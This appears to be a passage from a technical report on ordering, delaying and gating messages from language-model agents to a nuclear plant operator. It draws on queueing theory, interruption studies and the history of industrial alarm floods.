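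Priority is therefore most useful when the operator is close to overload or past it. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, report the same pattern for one radiologist who takes ten minutes per image and has a triage device that catches 95% of diseased cases. They estimate that the device saves about two minutes per diseased image at a load of 0.3 and about an hour at 0.8. The hour looks too high, because the mean wait under first-come, first-served order at that load is only 40 minutes. With their accuracy figures, the standard formulas give savings of roughly 3 and 36 minutes, so the benefit still rises steeply with load.

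The protection holds only while the top class is small. In a serious disturbance, many more messages may be significant. If the original example's rates were swapped, with 0.7 significant messages a minute and 0.1 routine ones, significant messages would wait 2.67 minutes and routine ones 13.3. Priority would then save a significant message 1.33 minutes instead of 3.11. The operator would need finer distinctions within the top class, which are harder to make than the one between a leak warning and a maintenance note.

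The formulas also describe long-run averages under steady, random arrivals, but a disturbance may last minutes and trigger several agents at once. Over such a short period, subtracting the rate at which the operator handles messages from the rate at which they arrive is more informative. If agents write 1.5 messages a minute and the operator can handle one, the operator is five messages behind after ten minutes. An operator who is also working at the control panels falls behind faster.

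Two frameworks for overseeing AI agents describe how to measure and plan for this kind of overload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long items have been waiting. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. *SARC* also allows the system to refuse by default any action that nobody has time to review. Both frameworks mainly cover approving actions, where refusal is often a safe default. Warnings have no such default, because ignoring one leaves the problem in place.

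### Starvation and ageing

When the total load reaches 1, the lowest class may never get the operator's attention, which is called starvation. Starvation may be acceptable for a note about a past event at another plant, but it is more dangerous for a slow trend that the system ranked as routine three hours ago and that has since worsened.

An ageing rule prevents starvation by raising a message's rank the longer it waits. Suppose every message gains one point a minute and significant messages start 20 points ahead of routine ones. A routine message that has waited more than 20 minutes then goes ahead of a significant one that has just arrived. The resulting order is the same as sorting messages by arrival time, with each significant message's arrival time set 20 minutes earlier.

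Ageing delays significant messages most when the operator is overloaded. Once the backlog of routine messages is more than 20 minutes old, new significant messages wait behind part of it, and their waits start to grow too. A designer could prevent this by letting old messages rise no higher than just below the top class, but messages in the bottom class could still go unread if the classes above it took up all of the operator's time.

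An ageing rule also creates a problem specific to language-model agents. Their messages are based on snapshots of the plant, so the messages the rule promotes are the most likely to be out of date. Hildebrandt proposes timestamps, freshness checks and warnings about stale answers. An agent could apply the same checks to its waiting messages and rewrite or withdraw an old one before it moves up the queue. The operator would then spend no time on a reading that has since returned to normal, and a trend that had worsened could move up because of its new value rather than its age.

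### What each ordering rule optimises

"Most important first" is only one of several rules that a queue could use, and each does well by a different measure.

| Rule | What it achieves | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Similar waits for everyone | Importance, length and deadlines |
| Shortest job first | The lowest average wait | Importance and deadlines |
| Weight divided by service time | The lowest total cost, if each message's cost grows steadily with time | Sudden harm after a deadline |
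| Earliest deadline first | Meets every deadline in a fixed set of messages, if any order can | How bad it is to miss each one |
| Most severe first | Reaches the worst problem soonest | Length and time left to act |

Shortest job first gives the shortest average wait, because a quick job holds up the jobs behind it only briefly. Virtamo compares it to letting someone with one page to copy go ahead of someone with a whole report. Researchers have also tried it in displays for human operators. In a control room, however, the serious messages may well take the longest to deal with.

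Suppose a possible leak takes six minutes to check and three routine messages take one minute each. Shortest job first gives an average wait of 1.5 minutes, but the leak goes last and waits three minutes. Checking the leak first raises the average wait to 5.25 minutes. If the operator has to finish the leak check within eight minutes, only checking it first meets the deadline, because shortest job first finishes it at nine minutes.

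A theorem in Odoni's lecture accounts for importance by giving each class a weight, equal to the harm done by each minute that one of its messages remains unresolved. Total harm is lowest if the operator serves classes in order of weight divided by mean service time, highest first. In the leak example, this puts the leak first only if its weight is more than six times that of a routine message, so a leak with five times the weight would go last.

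The theorem assumes that every extra minute of waiting adds the same amount of harm. Many hazards do little harm for a while and then a great deal once it is too late to act. Deadlines capture this better, but they leave out the size of the harm. Suppose problem A takes five minutes to fix and would do 100 units of harm, and problem B takes two minutes and would do 20.

If A is due in an hour and B in four minutes, the operator can meet both deadlines by starting with B, but would miss B's by starting with A. If A is instead due in six minutes, the operator can meet only one deadline. Under earliest deadline first, the operator would start with B, finish A a minute late and lose the 100 units. Under most severe first, the operator would start with A and lose only 20.

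A rule that aimed directly at safety significance would compare whole orderings of the waiting messages and choose the one with the least expected harm from missed deadlines. Software could easily compare all the possible orderings when only a few messages are waiting, but the rule would also need estimates of each message's harm, deadline and handling time. These estimates are harder to get, and errors in any of them could lead to misranking.

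### Restless bandits: ranking agents that keep changing

All of these rules treat a message as fixed while it waits, but the situation it describes may change. A robot that needs help may get stuck, or may solve its problem alone. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of which robots to help as a restless-bandit problem, in which a limited resource is divided among competing options that keep changing even when nobody attends to them.

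The solution gives each robot a number called the Whittle index. The index is the penalty per moment of operator time at which helping the robot stops being worthwhile, given its current state and its chances of failing or succeeding from there. Operators go to the robots with the highest positive indices. They may help a robot before it gets stuck, which a queue of help requests would not allow.

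In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index rule stayed within 1.13 times the optimal cost. In larger simulations, with up to 25 robots, it did better than every simpler rule tested. The worst of those sent operators to stuck robots, choosing at random when there were more stuck robots than operators. The simulations included no real operators, and the software was given each robot's probabilities of failure and recovery. A designer would have to estimate such probabilities for language-model agents, perhaps for each kind of plant disturbance.

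### Questions that agents might answer themselves

The Whittle index scores each robot separately. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that no method that scores each agent separately can always give the best order when agents have questions for a shared human and might also find the answers themselves.

In the paper's running example, several agents each handle one purchase for the same manager, and each lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do work that does not depend on it. It can also submit a question to the manager, which stays in the queue while the agent carries on. If a search finds the fact before the manager answers, the agent withdraws the question. The manager is available in any period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. A central controller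 makes all the decisions, including which question the manager answers.

The fact is in the records with probability p, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. Every failed search makes it more likely that the fact is not there at all. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. Eventually the agent does better to stop searching.

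The controller minimises the expected sum of four penalties: a weight for each period a task is unfinished, and a penalty for each search, each question submitted and each answer given. These penalties cover delay and effort. The model does not represent accidents, and a task's penalty per period stays the same however late the answer comes.

Wang and colleagues prove their negative result with an example in which the manager is always available and one search shows whether a fact is in the records. Task A has a weight of 4 and a 75% chance of finding its own answer, Task B has a weight of 1 and a 10% chance, and Task C has a weight of 0.5 and no chance. The table shows the expected total cost of each choice if the controller makes the best decisions afterwards.

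| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | **6.100** | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | **7.360** |

When only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first because it is urgent. Once C arrives, the manager should answer B first and let A search, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. A score based only on each task's own details would not change when C arrives, so it would keep A and B in the same order.

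A separate score can still be good, although the proof shows that it can't be perfect. In this example, always putting A ahead of B is 3.9% worse than the optimum when C is present, and always putting B ahead is 0.6% worse when C is absent. Wang and colleagues also note that approximate scores can be useful.

Ranking by weight is optimal in one special case, where every missing fact has to come from the human and no agent has other work left. Each answer then takes one period, so dividing weight by service time gives the same order as weight alone. Many safety warnings look more like this case than the general one, because an agent cannot stop a leak by searching the records. The negative result matters more for questions, and for warnings that an agent could confirm or withdraw by checking another sensor.

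### Putting a price on the human's attention

Finding the best plan exactly takes too long for more than a few tasks, so Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. It measures the effect of sharing attention by how much the cost rises when two tasks share one human instead of each having its own.

If two tasks with weights of 4 and 1 both need the human, have no other work left and can expect an answer only every other period, the lower-weight task waits two extra periods, so the pairwise penalty is 2. The policy estimates the future penalty of any situation by adding the single-task penalties and all the pairwise penalties. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future penalties. This is optimal when at most two facts are missing. When only the human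 can supply the missing facts, the total penalty is at most twice the optimum.

Across 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking, 29% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

Those comparisons combine two decisions, whether an agent should ask at all and which question the human should answer first. A fairer test compares the pairwise prices with a policy that plans the same way but treats each task as if no other task needed the human. That policy was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, though 21% above it in the worst case. In a separate set of simulations, the advantage of pairwise prices over that policy grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. For a control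 room with seven agents, most of the benefit would probably come from deciding sensibly when agents should ask.

In a small trial, language-model agents chose suppliers while a script played the manager. The agents made no errors, and pairwise pricing had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tying with two other policies in one of them. When the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, pairwise pricing saved an average of 11.2% compared with ignoring the other tasks. The standard deviation of that saving was 27.2%, and each setting had only ten cases.

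The policy also requires an estimate of how often the human will be available. When Wang and colleagues set this estimate 0.2 too low, the policy's average gap rose to 0.74%, slightly worse than the 0.53% for the policy that ignored the other tasks. An operator's availability is hardest to predict during a disturbance, and it can change within minutes. The model also assumes that availability in one period is independent of availability in the next, but an operator who has just started a long procedure will probably still be busy a minute later.

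## How do delivery controls work, and when should a message be held back?

Ranking determines which message the operator sees next, and delivery controls determine when. Showing a message immediately can interrupt the operator halfway through a valve check, but holding it for five minutes leaves less time to act on it.

### The controls an operator might have

Nuclear AI Wiki's *Delivery Modes* describes three ways for agent output to reach the operator: broadcast, the flow gate and the "heartbeat channel", which carries scheduled updates from agents that monitor continuously. The wiki's *Human Authority* and *HSI Architecture* (human-system interface) pages add ways to pause, mute or slow the agents and to change the display according to the plant's state.

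| Control | What it does | When it is useful | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Shows each message at once | Urgent safety information | Too much to read |
| Flow gate | Holds messages in a ranked queue until the operator asks for the next one | High workload | The operator learns something too late |
| Scheduled updates | Deliver a monitoring agent's reports at intervals the operator chooses | Background monitoring, shift handover | A finding waits for the next update |
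| Room pause | Stops output from every agent | Critical work directly on the plant | No agent can warn the operator |
| Mute | Silences one agent | An agent that is irrelevant for now | The operator forgets to unmute it |
| Delivery rate | Limits how fast messages appear | Busy periods | A backlog builds up out of sight |
| Display modes | Change what the screen emphasises | Normal, alert and emergency conditions | The wrong mode hides something useful |

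With an update every 15 minutes, a finding made at a random moment waits seven and a half minutes on average. But a schedule also lets the operator notice when an expected update has not come. The wiki's agent status panel serves a similar purpose by showing which agents are running, what each is working on, when each last reported and any errors. Hildebrandt warns that without such information, others in the room may treat a missing participant's silence as agreement.

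The pause described in the wiki stops the agents' output, while the one in the PSAM paper freezes their activity so that the operator can inspect the evidence, ask for a summary and then restart with a question to one agent. The difference matters because agents that keep working during a pause build up a queue, while frozen agents stop monitoring the plant. The plant's own alarms should keep working in either case.

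Display modes affect the prominence of information more than its timing. Alert mode makes safety-relevant advice easier to see, and emergency mode shows only critical readings and immediate actions. A mute could expire after a set time, as shelved alarms do in many plants.

The delivery modes in the PSAM paper mostly govern messages to agents. They affect the operator indirectly, because a question sent to one agent produces one reply instead of seven.

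### Holding information and blocking actions

An approval gate, which the wiki calls a governance gate, often fails safely. For example, if the operator ignores a coding tool's request to run a command, the command doesn't run. Ignoring a flow gate, however, leaves a warning unread.

The two gates can also interfere with each other. A request for approval is a message, so a flow gate that holds the request also stalls the action. The operator may not know that anything is waiting. An interface with both gates would have to let these requests through or at least show that one is pending. The problem is smaller in Hildebrandt's workroom because agents there only advise.

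According to the wiki, such controls must be part of the software, not instructions to the agents. A prompt telling an agent to stay quiet while the operator is busy makes silence more likely but cannot guarantee it. Models also have difficulty choosing the right moment to speak and tend to speak too early, according to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a test of AI participants in group chats.

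### One message's path through a flow gate

The two works describe most of the parts of a flow gate, though Hildebrandt does not explain step by step how one works. Suppose an agent notices the trend from the earlier example, a slow rise in flow into the reactor's cooling circuit that could mean a leak.

The agent reads the flow at 14:02 and finishes its message at 14:03. The software records both times, because the text is only as current as the reading behind it. It also records the source of the reading and the type of message, in this case a trend analysis. *HSI Architecture* lists five types: parameter assessments, procedure recommendations, trend analyses, alarm interpretations and projection summaries. With a fixed format, the gate can compare fields such as the flow rate, which would be harder to extract reliably from free text.

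Next, the software checks whether the message qualifies for the bypass, the rule that lets the most urgent messages through a closed gate. Suppose the bypass admits anything the crew must act on within ten minutes. The trend leaves the crew about an hour, so the message goes into the queue in second place. A counter shows the operator that two messages are waiting, with the type and age of each.

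At 14:09, the agent finds that the flow is rising faster. The software merges the new finding with the waiting message so the operator doesn't have to read about the same trend twice. It also repeats the bypass test, because a message that could wait at 14:03 may be urgent by 14:09. If the flow had returned to normal, the agent could have withdrawn the message instead.

Merging messages from different agents takes more care. Hildebrandt warns that a summary can remove a disagreement that later matters. A merged message might also give the impression that two agents confirmed each other's finding when they had only read the same sensor.

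At 14:12, the operator finishes a procedure step and asks for the next message. The trend message is now at the top of the queue, and the software reads the flow again before showing the message. If the new value is close to the one in the message, the message appears with its time and source. If not, the agent rewrites it first. The operator then acknowledges the message, which confirms that someone has seen it, but not that anyone agrees with it or has acted on it.

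The log keeps all these times, along with any version the software merged or the agent withdrew. An investigator could then tell whether a crew ignored a warning or never saw it. According to the wiki, agents working in parallel produce interleaved logs, which someone has to untangle to follow one agent's reasoning. Labelling each entry with its agent and message would make that easier.

### When a held message stops being true

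Suppose an agent correctly writes that a backup pump is available, but a maintenance crew takes the pump out of service while the message waits. The message is false by the time the operator reads it, though its wording hasn't changed. Hildebrandt calls the underlying problem synchrony mismatch, meaning that the plant runs continuously while a language model works from one snapshot at a time. A flow gate makes the mismatch worse by adding its holding time to the model's writing time.

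A rough calculation shows how much a queue raises the risk that a message is out of date. Suppose the facts behind a message change at random, once every 20 minutes on average. If the message takes 30 seconds to write and appears immediately, there is a 2% chance that something has changed. If it then waits ten minutes in a queue, the chance is 41%. In a disturbance where the facts change every two minutes on average, the chance is 22% without the queue and over 99% with it.

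Hildebrandt's remedies include cancellation and revalidation. Cancellation stops an agent partway through a reply, or removes a waiting message, as soon as a fact the reply or message depends on changes. Revalidation checks those facts again just before the operator sees the message.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) applies both ideas to agents that operate a computer. Its system, NightWatch, monitors the screen while the agent is reasoning. In one example, the agent was reasoning about an alarm on one server when a second server turned red. NightWatch cancelled the reasoning, and the agent then restarted and dealt with the new alarm. In another, the agent had to click a square of a certain colour, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit the wrong square.

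These examples concern actions, and a discarded click wastes only a few seconds. But a discarded warning could have been the operator's only notice of a problem, so a gate should label an outdated warning or have the agent rewrite it instead of silently deleting it.

A strict cancellation rule could cancel every message during a fast transient, because readings may change before any agent finishes writing. Each message therefore needs limits within which it remains valid, such as a range for the flow rate. Hildebrandt recommends a freshness threshold for plant readings but gives no values.

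### Four ways to interrupt someone

The most direct evidence on timing comes from an experiment by Daniel McFarlane. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, uses the example of a person who supervises a drone while eight software agents look for events that could affect its mission. The agents could interrupt in four ways:

- Immediate: the person has to stop and deal with the agent at once.
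- Negotiated: the agent announces that it has something, and the person decides when to deal with it.
- Mediated: a separate program decides when the agents may interrupt.
- Scheduled: the agents interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

A flow gate is closest to negotiated interruption, as long as it shows when a message has arrived. Broadcast is less disruptive than immediate interruption because the operator can keep working while new text appears.

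To compare the methods, 36 people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each 4.5-minute trial had 59 jumpers and 80 interruptions. Each interruption was a quick puzzle about matching shapes or colours, which covered the game while it continued.

In the immediate condition, each puzzle appeared as soon as it was due. In the negotiated condition, a 0.15-second flash announced it, and the player pressed a key to open it. In the mediated condition, software held puzzles back while many jumpers were on screen, but let them through once the queue grew too long. In the scheduled condition, the waiting puzzles appeared every 25 seconds.

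Players saved the most jumpers with negotiated interruption and the fewest with scheduled interruption. They finished puzzles soonest with immediate interruption but also made the most matching errors. They left more puzzles late or unfinished with negotiated interruption than with immediate. Mediated interruption was neither best nor worst on any of the six measures reported earlier in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999).

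McFarlane concluded that negotiated interruption is best overall, but that immediate interruption is better when small differences in promptness are critical. This fits a flow gate with a bypass for urgent warnings. Seventeen players liked negotiated interruption best, but nine ranked it third or last.

The result applies only partly to a control room. The puzzles arrived every three and a half seconds on average and had nothing to do with the game, whereas an agent's message may help the operator with the current task. The instructions also gave the game and the puzzles equal importance, and players took the puzzles in the order they arrived. The experiment therefore tested control over timing without ranking by importance.

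### Weighing delay against interruption

McFarlane's players decided for themselves when to switch. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed a rule that software could use to make this decision for email. The software should alert the user if the expected cost of delay is higher than the expected cost of interruption. In its simplest form, the rule is to alert when

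r × D > c

Here r is the expected harm per minute of delay, D is how many minutes the message would otherwise wait, and c is the expected cost of interrupting. The software calculates r by averaging over how serious the message might be, and c by averaging over what the user might be doing, which it infers from evidence such as the calendar, the open program and sounds in the office.

Suppose a message has a 10% chance of being serious, in which case each minute of delay does 20 points of harm, and a 90% chance of being routine, in which case each minute does 0.1 points. Then r is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.09 points per minute. Suppose an interruption does 10 points of harm. If the operator would check the list in four minutes anyway, waiting does 8.4 points of harm, so the software should hold the message. If the operator would not look for six minutes, waiting does 12.5 points of harm, so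 an alert is worthwhile.

So the same message can justify an alert for an operator who rarely checks the list but not for one who checks it often. Operators absorbed in a diagnosis check less often, which strengthens the case for alerting them.

Horvitz and colleagues extend the rule to groups of messages. Three messages that would each save 4 points do not justify three separate interruptions that each lose 10. A single alert about all three would save 12, so it is worthwhile if the interruption loses less than that. The calculation assumes that the messages are independent, and the paper notes that it can overestimate the value of related ones. Several agents responding to the same alarm would often produce related messages.

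Some systems have used versions of the rule. *Time-Critical Reasoning* traces the cost-of-delay measure to Vista-I, a decision-support system that used it to decide which information to display first. Microsoft's web page on *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* describes Priorities, an email system that the company introduced internally in 1998. It sorted messages by their expected cost of delay and was an ancestor of Outlook's later inbox filtering. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* describes asking users how many dollars they would pay to avoid an interruption or a delay. A nuclear accident is much harder to put a price on than a lost email, so a control room would need estimates of harm from safety analysts.

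### Holding a message for a limited time

Achloptas and Horvitz develop a compromise called bounded deferral. If the user is busy when a message arrives, the software holds it until the user is free or until a maximum holding time runs out, whichever comes first. With a limit of t, the expected total cost is

W(t) = [c + f(t)] × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × [−g′(s)] ds

In this formula, f(t) is the harm done by a delay of t, and g(t) is the chance that the user is still busy at time t. The first term covers users who are still busy at the limit and suffer both the delay and the interruption. The integral covers those who become free earlier and suffer only the delay.

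Suppose a busy user becomes free at a constant rate λ. Holding the message for one more moment adds harm at the rate f′(t), but it also gives the user a chance to become free, which saves λc on average. The software should keep holding the message while f′(t) is less than λc. The best limit is the point where the two are equal and the harm is accelerating, and the software should interrupt then.

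Suppose a busy operator becomes free after five minutes on average, so λ is 0.2 per minute, and the penalty c for an interruption is again 10 points. Then λc is 2 points per minute. The table compares three messages. For the slow leak, the harm per minute starts at zero and rises by 0.25 points every minute.

| Message | Harm per minute | Cost of interrupting now | Cost of waiting until free | Best policy and its cost |
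|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance note | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | Wait until free: 0.5 |
| Slow leak | 0.25 × minutes waited | 10 | 6.25 | Hold for at most 8 minutes: 5.0 |
| Fast leak | 6 | 10 | 30 | Interrupt now: 10 |

The message about the slow leak can be held for up to eight minutes, when the leak's harm reaches 2 points per minute. By then, there is an 80% chance that the operator has become free and seen the message without being interrupted.

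If a disturbance instead keeps the operator busy for 20 minutes on average, the threshold λc falls to 0.5 points per minute, and the best limit for the slow leak drops from eight minutes to two. Holding the message until the operator is free would lose 100 points, compared with 9.5 under the two-minute limit. Waiting makes less sense when the operator is likely to stay busy for longer.

Interruptions may also do more harm during a disturbance. If the harm from an interruption rises from 10 points to 40, the best limit returns to eight minutes, with an expected harm of 33 points. That is still a third of the harm from holding the message indefinitely.

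The evidence that short limits work comes from offices. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) analysed 4,803 busy periods among 113 Microsoft employees. These lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within one or two minutes. For two employees, the paper also compared a week of email with the times when each was busy. Holding messages for at most four minutes would have cut alerts during busy periods from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other.

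The researchers treat the length of a busy period as the maximum wait. This is true for each message, but the average wait can exceed the average busy period because more messages arrive during long periods than short ones. With the reported mean of 43 seconds and standard deviation of 52, a message arriving at a random busy moment would wait about 53 seconds on average. That is still short, but a control-room crew may stay busy for much longer, in which case most held messages would reach the holding limit and interrupt anyway.

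### Waiting for a natural break

Busy people pause between subtasks, and Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether those pauses are better moments for interruptions. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They then used the points on which most people agreed to predict good and bad moments to interrupt.

Another 16 people then edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web. During each task, a full-screen news item could appear at a predicted good moment, a predicted bad moment or a random one. In the editing task, for example, a good moment was just after someone finished a correction, and a bad one was while they were typing it.

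Participants were 56% less annoyed by interruptions at the good moments than at the bad ones, and 43% less annoyed than at random ones. Timing also affected their ratings of frustration, time pressure and mental effort, but made no significant difference to how well they thought they had performed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people feel than about whether they make fewer mistakes, and mistakes matter more in a control room.

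The experimenter in that study watched the screen and triggered each interruption by hand. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) instead used statistical models to detect breaks. The models found breaks reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling major breaks from minor ones. Notifications at breaks caused less frustration and faster reactions than immediate ones. According to *A Framework for Intelligent Notification Management in Multitasking Domains*, how disruptive an interruption is depends on how major the break is, so confusing the types would lose some of the benefit.

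Breaks may be easier to detect in a control room than in an office because operators follow written procedures, and a computerised procedure could signal the gate when they complete a step. But some steps take a long time, and an operator diagnosing an unfamiliar fault may not be following a procedure at all, so messages held for a break still need a maximum holding time.

### Gates that respond to workload

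A gate could also estimate how busy the operator is and hold more messages when the workload is high. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* similarly suggests that software for monitoring teams of agents could tolerate larger deviations before alerting, or postpone some types of alert, in stressful situations. The paper also warns that people under stress will quickly discard an aid that alerts them every second.

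McFarlane's mediated condition was a simple gate of this kind that measured workload by the number of jumpers on screen. Players did not save significantly more jumpers with it than with immediate interruption, and they saved fewer than when they controlled the timing themselves. A better measure of workload might improve the results, but McFarlane also cites the concern that supervising the mediator becomes a task in itself.

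The main recent example from the nuclear field is *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a system designed for digital control rooms. One part simulates the operator's attention and memory to estimate workload and the time needed for each task. Another uses a language model to estimate the probability of human error in the current situation. A "Governance Safety Gate" combines these estimates to calculate the risk of each action the system proposes.

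When the risk is low, the system may help the operator move between screens. When the risk is high, it may only suggest actions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator must approve them. The system is an approval gate that responds to workload, and it does not hold messages back. It could even give the operator more to read, because a high estimated workload leads to an explanation and a request for approval.

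The evidence for NuHF-Claw is thin. Graduate students carried out shutdown procedures on a full-scale simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, for 20 to 40 minutes each. The paper first reports three students but later refers to six participants. It reports that the estimated times and workloads agreed closely with cursor recordings and questionnaires, but does not compare performance with and without the gate.

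The students also marked off each step on a card, which eliminated errors of omission. Missing a warning is an error of this kind, so the trials could not show whether the system makes such errors more or less likely. Estimating the probability of error can take up to 150 seconds, and the operator's workload may have changed by then. Xiao and colleagues leave tests with active control-room crews to future work.

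An accurate estimate of workload would not be enough to control a flow gate. In the slow-leak example, the best holding time depended on how long the operator would stay busy and how much harm an interruption would do. Most messages can safely wait if a very busy operator will be free in a minute, but not if the operator has an hour of work ahead.

### When the operator leaves the gate shut

A flow gate lets operators decide when to read messages, so an overloaded operator may leave them unread. McFarlane's experiment suggests that this is a real danger. McFarlane reports that players in the negotiated condition procrastinated over the puzzles. Some used a strategy McFarlane calls "put out fires", in which they kept to the game while it was busy, let the puzzles queue up, and cleared them once hardly any jumpers were left. During a plant disturbance, the workload might not ease in time for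 the operator to act on the waiting messages.

The main protection is a bypass that lets urgent safety messages through while other messages are held back. The wiki recommends broadcast for urgent safety-significant information and a flow gate when workload is high, and using the two together amounts to a bypass. The bypass should also work when the operator has muted an agent. Designers have to decide whether it should work during a pause, which the wiki describes as silencing the whole system.

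But the bypass fails if the software rates a message too low, because the gate then holds it back. Agents' wording is a weak basis for that rating, as the example of the fan and the leak shows. A test based on plant readings and the time left to act would be less vulnerable to misleading wording, but it would work only for problems the designers had foreseen.

A bypass may also miss a danger spread over several messages. A slow rise in the flow into the cooling circuit, slightly higher humidity in the containment building and a little more water in a drainage sump could each be too minor to pass, but together indicate a leak. To catch this, software would have to test the held messages as a group. The SA Bridge, the agent that condenses the other agents' output, could do this even while the gate is closed.

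In a serious disturbance, so many messages may qualify that the gate works almost like broadcast. The software would then need to rank and merge the messages that pass the gate as well as those it holds back.

Less urgent messages need a maximum holding time, after which the software could show a one-line version instead of the full text. A visible count of waiting messages, with the age of the oldest, would also remind the operator that the software is holding messages back.

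A message that passes the gate may still go unnoticed, as many unexpected events did in the flight-simulator studies. The software could require the operator to acknowledge every message that uses the bypass and, if they don't do so within a minute or so, send the message to another crew member.

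## What have alarm systems in plants and cockpits shown about ordering and suppression?

Industrial plants were ranking and suppressing machine-generated warnings decades before language models existed, so alarm systems provide the longest test of both practices. An alarm is much simpler than an agent's message, since it usually means that one sensor reading has crossed a preset limit, and its wording never changes. Operators still struggle when many alarms arrive together.

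### Too many alarms at once

In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor, and the core partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms came on in the control room in the first few minutes, and that the operators had difficulty picking out the significant ones.

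A second inquiry, the Rogovin report, explained why the alarms were of so little use. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, which John O'Hara and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2000, summarises its findings. Alarm lights flashed in almost random places, and some important ones were outside the operators' direct view. Important alarms made the same sound as minor ones. A single button silenced every sound and stopped every light from flashing, so operators who wanted quiet also lost the flashing that marked new alarms.

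The plant's computer printed alarms in the order they arrived. They arrived faster than the printer could print them, and the commission found that it fell more than two and a half hours behind events.

Engineers call this an alarm flood. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a British engineering institution, says a flood starts when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. In normal operation, the target is about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond.

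*Principles for alarm system design* (2001), which Hildebrandt's institute wrote for Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, also gives limits on alarm rates during major disturbances. Less than one alarm a minute should be manageable, two to ten are hard to cope with, and more than ten will very likely lead the operator to stop using the alarm system. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in eleven minutes, or 25 a minute, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

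### How the standards set a priority

Three documents guide most of the process industry: the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and the British industry guide EEMUA 191. In all three, an alarm means the operator needs to act. If the operator has nothing to do, the information belongs on a status display or in a log.

In a review called rationalisation, a team of specialists decides which alarms to keep. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA), the team records each alarm's trigger limit, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do, and the alarm's priority. In Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, the team first works out the consequence of inaction, then the time the operator has to respond, and then assigns a priority based on both.

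Many companies combine consequence and time in a matrix. The one below is invented for illustration.

| Time left to act | Minor consequence | Serious consequence | Severe consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes | Low | Low | Medium |
| 10 to 30 minutes | Low | Medium | High |
| Less than 10 minutes | Medium | High | High |

Suppose a tank of flammable liquid is filling at 2 centimetres a minute, and a high-level alarm sounds when the liquid is 40 centimetres below the rim. The tank will overflow in 20 minutes. The inlet valve takes five minutes to close, so the operator has 15 minutes to act. The alarm gets high priority because a spill could cause a fire. The same alarm on a water tank would get low priority because a spill would do little harm.

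The team could extend the operator's time to 35 minutes by moving the alarm to 80 centimetres below the rim, and the priority would then drop to medium. But the alarm would also go off more often during ordinary filling, and operators learn to discount alarms that usually mean nothing.

The matrix resolves some of the conflicts between severity and deadlines described earlier. If a severe problem is due in an hour and a serious one in four minutes, the matrix puts the serious one first, and the operator can deal with both in time. If the severe problem is due in six minutes instead, both get high priority, and the matrix doesn't rank one above the other. Its time estimates are also fixed in advance, so an alarm keeps its old priority even if the tank fills twice as fast as the team assumed.

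A high-priority alarm may not always be important for safety, either. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* describes how the chemical company Solvay based its matrix on its corporate risk criteria, which cover assets, quality and productivity as well as people and the environment. An alarm about a spoiled batch could therefore rank alongside one about a possible injury.

### A limit on how much can be urgent

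The standards recommend that about 5% of alarms have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. An interface that marks most alarms as urgent doesn't help the operator choose between them. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that a larger share of high-priority alarms means either the plant is grossly unsafe or the priorities are wrong.

Plants often give high priority to more than the recommended 5% of alarms. In the alarm data that Hills analysed for a university thesis, the high-priority share averaged roughly 25% to 30%, five to six times the recommendation. At Milford Haven, 87% of the alarms in the system had high priority. In a flood of 100 alarms, an operator would have five to read first under the recommended split, 25 to 30 under Hills's figures, and 87 at Milford Haven if the alarms that sounded had the same mix as those in the system.

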